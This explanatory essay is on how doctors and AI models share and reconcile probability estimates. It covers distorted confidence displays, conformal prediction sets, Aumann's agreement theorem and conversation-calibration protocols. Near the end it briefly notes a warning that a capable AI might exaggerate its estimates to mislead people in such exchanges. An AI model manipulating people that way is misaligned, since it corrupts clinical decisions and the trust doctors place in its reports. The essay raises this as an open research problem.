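When people work with an AI, knowing how much to trust their own judgment helps them decide whose answer to use. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some people calibrate their confidence. When those people disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than others to go with whichever of the two was more confident. This is sensible if both the person and the AI are calibrated, but not if either is overconfident.

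### Other readers, and readers who learn

The displays that helped people distorted the AI's confidence in opposite directions. Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated it to improve the decisions people made with the AI's advice. In the white blood cell experiment, a display that understated the AI's confidence improved people's unaided judgment. A hospital that uses one system for both purposes can't choose one distortion that suits both.

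Readers interpret probabilities differently, even when they use them for the same purpose. Suppose a forecaster displays 90% when the calibrated probability is 79%. A reader with γ = 0.71 will act on 79%, as intended. But another reader may use the 90% as it stands, and a computer program certainly will. A builder who adds up the forecasts for 100 such days will plan for 90 wet days instead of 79. The forecasts therefore lose the main practical advantage of calibration, which is that any user can rely on the same numbers.

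The correction may also wear off. A reader who keeps a record will discover that a displayed 90% means a 79% chance. If the reader then gives 79% the usual weight, they will treat it as 67%, just as they would have if the forecaster had displayed 79% from the start.

People can learn this kind of translation quickly. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answer was right using only its stated confidence. After each of 50 trials, the participants found out whether they had judged correctly.

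| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, people did as well with exaggerated or understated confidence as with the standard display. Reversed confidence was much harder to use, and 44% of the people who saw it never reliably learned how. But the task was unusually easy to learn, because feedback was immediate and the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. A doctor who learns the correct diagnosis weeks later, or never, may keep treating distorted confidence as accurate.

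So a distortion is most likely to last, and to mislead people, where feedback is poor. Telling people about it also has a drawback. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who were told that their AI was miscalibrated recognised the problem, compared with just over a quarter of those who weren't told. But the people who were told also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and their gains hardly improved. They had been told the direction of the error but had only ten tasks to work out its size, which may explain why they didn't learn to correct for it as the people with 50 trials did.

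*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any version altered for teaching. That seems right for training, where the goal is to improve the learner's later judgment. The evidence for altering the probability in decisions about real patients is weak, because the participants were members of the public, and their accuracy improved most clearly when the advice was much more accurate than they were.

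### Sets of possible answers

Another way to avoid misread probabilities is not to show any. A doctor who looks at a photograph of a skin condition could get a short list of diagnoses instead, with a guarantee that such lists contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain how a method called conformal prediction produces these lists:

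1. Take past patients whose diagnosis is known and whom the developers didn't use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th lowest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

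If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the 90 lowest, in which case the right diagnosis is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for all of the 80% of patients who are easy to diagnose and for half of the others, they still contain it for 90% of patients overall. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers sometimes wrongly describe these lists as measures of uncertainty for an individual patient.

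The guarantee also isn't enough for the doctor to decide what to do. Suppose the model is calibrated and gives one patient a 16% chance of melanoma and an 80% chance of psoriasis, and gives another patient the reverse. Both patients get the same list. If a needless referral does 0.2 units of harm and a missed melanoma does 0.8, the doctor should refer patients whose chance of melanoma is at least 20%. That means referring only the second patient, but the doctor can't tell the two apart from the list.

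Doctors therefore have to add something of their own, and Hullman and colleagues describe several ways they might do it. In one example, conditions A, B and C have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a list with a 95% guarantee contains only B and C.

| How the reader uses the list | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the list 95% and divides it according to the prior probabilities | 5% | 63% | 32% |
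| Treats everything on the list as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Prepares for the worst condition on the list | – | – | – |

The third reader needs no probabilities and chooses the action whose worst outcome under B or C is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best policy for someone who knows only the list and its guarantee and wants to limit worst-case harm. Someone who wants the best average result would need to know how often each condition occurs among patients with that list. A record of past cases could show this, but the reader would then rely more on the record than on the guarantee.

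Lists can still help in practice, partly because a longer list indicates more doubt. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. Hullman and colleagues describe the effects in such experiments as relatively small. In one study, the biggest advantage of conformal lists over a fixed number of top answers with probabilities was 4 percentage points, on images unlike those the model was trained on.

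A list has the same limitation as a calibrated probability for an expert who knows something the model doesn't. A patient might mention that a parent had melanoma, which the photograph can't show. The 90% guarantee holds on average over all patients, so among patients with that family history, the right diagnosis could be missing from the list far more than 10% of the time.

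## A doctor and a model that exchange estimates until they agree

In most of the cases so far, the model gives its forecast once and the doctor decides how to use it. The model never receives the information that the patient's parent had melanoma or that three colleagues are in hospital. One proposal is for the doctor to reply with an estimate and the model to revise its own in response, repeating this until the two estimates are close.

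### Why a fixed rule for merging isn't enough

It would be simpler to collect one estimate from each and merge them by a fixed rule, such as taking the average. Suppose a model and a doctor each put every patient's risk of infection at either 20% or 60%, and two hospitals have 100 patients each:

| Model | Doctor | Patients | Infected in hospital 1 | Infected in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
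| 60% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 0 | 10 |

The model and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated in both hospitals. If needless treatment and missed infections are equally bad, the rules compare as follows:

| Whom to treat | Right decisions in hospital 1 | In hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model puts at 60% | 70 | 70 |
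| Patients the doctor puts at 60% | 70 | 70 |
| Patients whose average estimate is at least 50% | 60 | 80 |
| Patients whom either puts at 60% | 80 | 60 |

In hospital 1, averaging the two estimates does worse than relying on the doctor alone or the model alone. In hospital 2, the rule that does worse than either alone is to treat whenever at least one of the two estimates favors treatment. Each pair of estimates is as common in one hospital as in the other, so you can't tell from the estimates alone which rule to use.

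Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situation, be right less often than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

The one exception is a party who is certain. If a calibrated doctor says 0% or 100%, following the doctor is always safe. Following a doctor who says 95% isn't always safe, because the actual rate may be far from 95% among the patients for whom the model disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

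A hospital with a record of both parties' estimates and the outcomes could do better, since the record would show which outcomes followed each pair of estimates there. But the estimates may leave out information that matters. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example structured like the one below.

Suppose half of all patients are ill and half take a certain drug, independently of each other. Illness and the drug each add 1 to a blood reading that is otherwise 0. The model has the reading, and the doctor knows who takes the drug. If the reading is 1, the model gives a 50% chance of illness. The doctor also says 50%, because taking the drug is unrelated to being ill. No rule for combining these two estimates can determine whether the patient is ill.

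But a doctor who sees the model's 50% before answering can work out whether the patient is ill. The doctor can infer from the 50% that the reading is 1. If the patient takes the drug, the drug explains the reading and the patient is well; otherwise, the patient is ill.

### Why Bayesians can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved the classic theorem about such exchanges in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It concerns two people who start with a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities given the same information, and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the numbers, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

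Here is a medical version of Aumann's own example, with four equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Infected | What the doctor can tell | What the model can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A or B | A, B or C |
| B | No | A or B | A, B or C |
| C | No | C or D | A, B or C |
| D | Yes | C or D | D |

For a patient of kind A, the doctor's probability is 50% and the model's is 33%. Each could even work out the other's number in advance, but that isn't enough to make them agree. They have to exchange the numbers:

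1. The model gives 33%, which tells the doctor that the patient isn't of kind D.
2. The doctor still says 50%. With a patient of kind C, the doctor would now be sure that there was no infection and would say 0%.
3. The doctor's 50% therefore rules out kind C, and the model moves to 50%.

The proof of the theorem starts with the set of all situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. The doctor's probability for the event is the same number, q, in every one of these situations, so the event has probability q over the whole set. By the same argument, the model's probability is also the probability of the event over the whole set, so the two probabilities are equal.

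Agreement can take several rounds, partly because an estimate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, people predict the next toss of a coin whose bias they don't know. Someone who has seen one head estimates the chance of heads at 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail.

Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two Bayesians who take turns announcing their estimates come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages. This limit doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. They can also send just "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers and still agree in a number of rounds of the same order.

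Real people don't exchange estimates this way. Aaronson points out that if one Bayesian says 5% and another answers 90%, the second should expect the first's next estimate to be 90% on average. In real arguments, few people expect to change the other person's mind that much.

The calculations are also too hard to carry out. Both parties need a prior over every possible state of the world, including what the other might know. Aaronson gives a way to imitate the Bayesians by sampling, but the computation required grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and he calls the method impractical.

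### Conversation calibration

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, reach nearly the same conclusion without a prior. They require only that each party's estimate be calibrated given that estimate and the other party's last one. In symbols, every round must satisfy

E[y | own estimate is v, other's last estimate is v′] = v, for all v and v′.

This condition is called conversation calibration. The doctor's first estimates don't meet it in either hospital. The ten patients whom the model puts at 60% and the doctor at 20% are all infected in hospital 1 and all free of infection in hospital 2, so a doctor who has seen the model's 60% can't keep saying 20%. To give these ten patients a separate estimate and meet the condition, the doctor has to say 100% in hospital 1 and 0% in hospital 2. Saying 60% for all 50 patients whom the model puts at 60% would also meet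 the condition, because 30 of the 50 are infected in each hospital, but it would ignore what the doctor knows.

A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically. The condition is much weaker than full Bayesian reasoning because it depends only on the last two numbers in the conversation. If both parties use multiples of 10%, there are 121 pairs of estimates to check in each round. Checking every possible sequence of five estimates would mean checking 161,051 groups.

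A patient in the tutorial by Collina and colleagues gets first estimates of 10% and 95% for the risk of sepsis. Suppose the model goes first and the conversation ends when two successive estimates are less than 10 points apart:

| Round | Party | Estimate | Gap from the last estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 10% | – |
| 2 | Doctor | 95% | 85 points |
| 3 | Model | 35% | 60 points |
| 4 | Doctor | 68% | 33 points |
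| 5 | Model | 65% | 3 points |

Conversation calibration requires the estimates to be calibrated at each step. Of the patients for whom the doctor says 95% after the model's 10%, 95% must develop sepsis. If the model then gives 35% for some of these patients, 35% of that group must develop it.

This patient must be unusual. If the doctor's 95% is calibrated, only 5% of patients given that estimate stay free of sepsis. Among those the model then puts at 35%, 65% stay free of it, so this subgroup can make up at most 5/65, or about 8%, of the patients the doctor puts at 95%.

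### Why the disagreements run out

The proof that conversations end quickly depends on squared error. Each large disagreement reduces it, and there is only so much to reduce.

1. In a group where the event happens at rate v, an estimate of u has an average squared error of v(1 − v) + (u − v)². Changing the estimate from u to v therefore reduces the error by (u − v)². When the doctor correctly answers 10% with 95%, the error in that group falls by 0.85² = 0.72, from 0.77 to 0.05.
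2. A conversation continues only if the last two estimates are at least ε apart. Each round therefore saves at least ε² on average for the patients still under discussion afterwards.
3. While more than a share δ of all patients are still under discussion, each round reduces the average error over all patients by at least δε².
4. That average starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

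For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds, so for at least 90% of patients, the doctor and the model come within 10 percentage points of each other in 1,000 rounds or fewer.

No clinic could use a conversation that long, but the figure describes an extreme case. The first estimates would have to be certain and wrong for every patient, and the doctor and the model would then have to disagree about a tenth of the patients, by barely 10 points, in round after round. Calibrated estimates have an average squared error of at most 0.25, so once both are calibrated, the limit is about 250 rounds. If they disagreed by 20 points about every patient, each round would reduce the error by 0.04, and they could continue to disagree that much for only six rounds.

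Aaronson, however, constructs a case where two Bayesians who announce their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages to agree, because each message settles one disagreement and creates another. In the same case, a method that deliberately adds noise to the messages needs only two.

If the doctor and the model are both conversation calibrated, each new estimate is at least as accurate on average as the one before. A hospital could therefore stop the exchange after two or three rounds, even if they haven't agreed, and use the latest estimate.

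The doctor and the model could exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, which may suit doctors better. They would agree once each rates the other's choice as within ε of the best, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* proves a limit of 1/(εδ) rounds for this version, or 100 in the example, however many diagnoses are possible.

### Agreeing on a bad number

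Agreement does not guarantee that the final estimate uses everything the two parties know. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give a simple counterexample. Two people each see one of two fair coin tosses, and the event they are predicting happens if the results differ. Each toss alone reveals nothing about the event, so both people say 50% and agree immediately. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the event happens.

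Both people are conversation calibrated, and talking longer wouldn't help because their estimates never reveal their tosses. A doctor and a model could be in the same position if a drug helped patients with one gene variant and harmed those with another, but only the doctor knew who took it and only the model had the genetic data.

Information can also go unused because of how the model produces its replies. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* shows how to make any existing model conversation-calibrated. The method leaves the model's first estimate unchanged. Each later reply comes from a separate set of running corrections for that round and for the range containing the doctor's last estimate, much like the method used by the forecaster who knows nothing about the weather. These later replies therefore depend on the doctor's estimate and past outcomes, but no longer on the patient's record.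 The final estimate is still at least as accurate on average as both the model's first estimate and the doctor's first reply, but it may be far from the best they could do together.

*Collaborative Prediction* therefore requires more of both parties. Across all the cases where a party gives a certain estimate after a certain estimate from the other, the party's squared error must be no higher than that of any rule, from a chosen class, that uses only that party's own information. This condition, a version of having no swap regret, means the model has to keep using the patient's record throughout the conversation.

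Even this can't help with the two coins, so the result needs a condition on the information itself. The two examples differ as follows:

| Average squared error | Blood reading and drug | Two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First party's information alone | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Second party's information alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both parties' information | 0 | 0 |

Frongillo and colleagues proposed the condition that the two parties' information be substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Under this condition, two Bayesians who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. In the blood example, the conversation leads to the right answer even though the condition isn't met. Knowing about the drug doesn't reduce the error on its own, but it reduces the error by 0.125 for someone who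 has the reading.

*Collaborative Prediction* replaces this with a weaker condition called weak learning. If a rule that uses both parties' information can beat the best constant forecast, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, at least slightly. This must hold in every possible population, including any subgroup of patients.

In the blood example, the reading is informative across all patients. Among patients with a reading of 1, the reading can't help tell who is ill, but knowing about the drug can. In the example with two coins, neither party alone can improve on 50%, although together they could be right every time.

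If the condition holds and both parties meet the stricter requirement, then over enough cases and rounds their final estimates become as accurate on average as the best rule in the class that uses both parties' information. The condition is also necessary for this approach, because without it both parties can meet the requirement and still be less accurate than a rule that uses all their information.

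"Pooling all the information" here means matching the best rule of a certain type. The condition holds for linear rules of limited size, which add up weighted pieces of information. The blood example needs only such a rule, which subtracts 1 from the reading if the patient takes the drug. For the two coins, the best linear rule is to say 50% every time, so matching it requires no information about either coin.

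Getting close to the best linear rule may also take many rounds. For two Bayesians, the upper bound on the gap in squared error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

### Could a doctor do this?

Conversation calibration would be hard for a doctor to achieve. A doctor who counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists tended to do, might answer the model's 40% with 80% when the true rate is still 40%. By the formula in step 1, that reply raises the squared error by 0.4² = 0.16.

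If the model is conversation calibrated, its next estimate corrects for the doctor's errors on average, whatever the doctor does. But a doctor who keeps insisting on 80% can prolong the conversation indefinitely, because the limit on the number of rounds is guaranteed only if both parties are calibrated.

Software could recalibrate the doctor's replies, as a developer can recalibrate a model's, but this requires a long record of cases. For ε = δ = 0.1, the method in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is a billion before constants and far more than any doctor sees in a career. It also doubles the limit on rounds to 2,000. The guarantee covers any sequence of patients, even one chosen to make the method fail, so ordinary patients might require far fewer cases.

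The doctor and the model must also receive the true outcome after every case. Hospitals usually have further test results only for patients whose X-rays looked suspicious, and a record limited to those patients could make an estimate look calibrated when it isn't. If the agreed estimate determines the treatment, it can also change the outcome used to check it, as with the cancer patients who lost their radiotherapy.

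The theory also assumes that both sides are honest. A doctor who wants a certain treatment for a patient could exaggerate to move the model's estimate, and *Collaborative Prediction* warns that a capable AI might mislead people in the same way. Designing conversations that neither side can manipulate is an open problem.

The evidence for the method is mathematical. In April 2025, *Collaborative Prediction* left testing to future work. It noted that realistic tests with people would probably be difficult, and suggested starting with pairs of models that have different kinds of data, such as scans and doctors' notes. The 2026 tutorial by Collina and colleagues presents the method but reports no test on people. The radiologists and card players described earlier saw the AI's estimate once and never got a reply to their own, so those experiments can't show whether more rounds would have helped.
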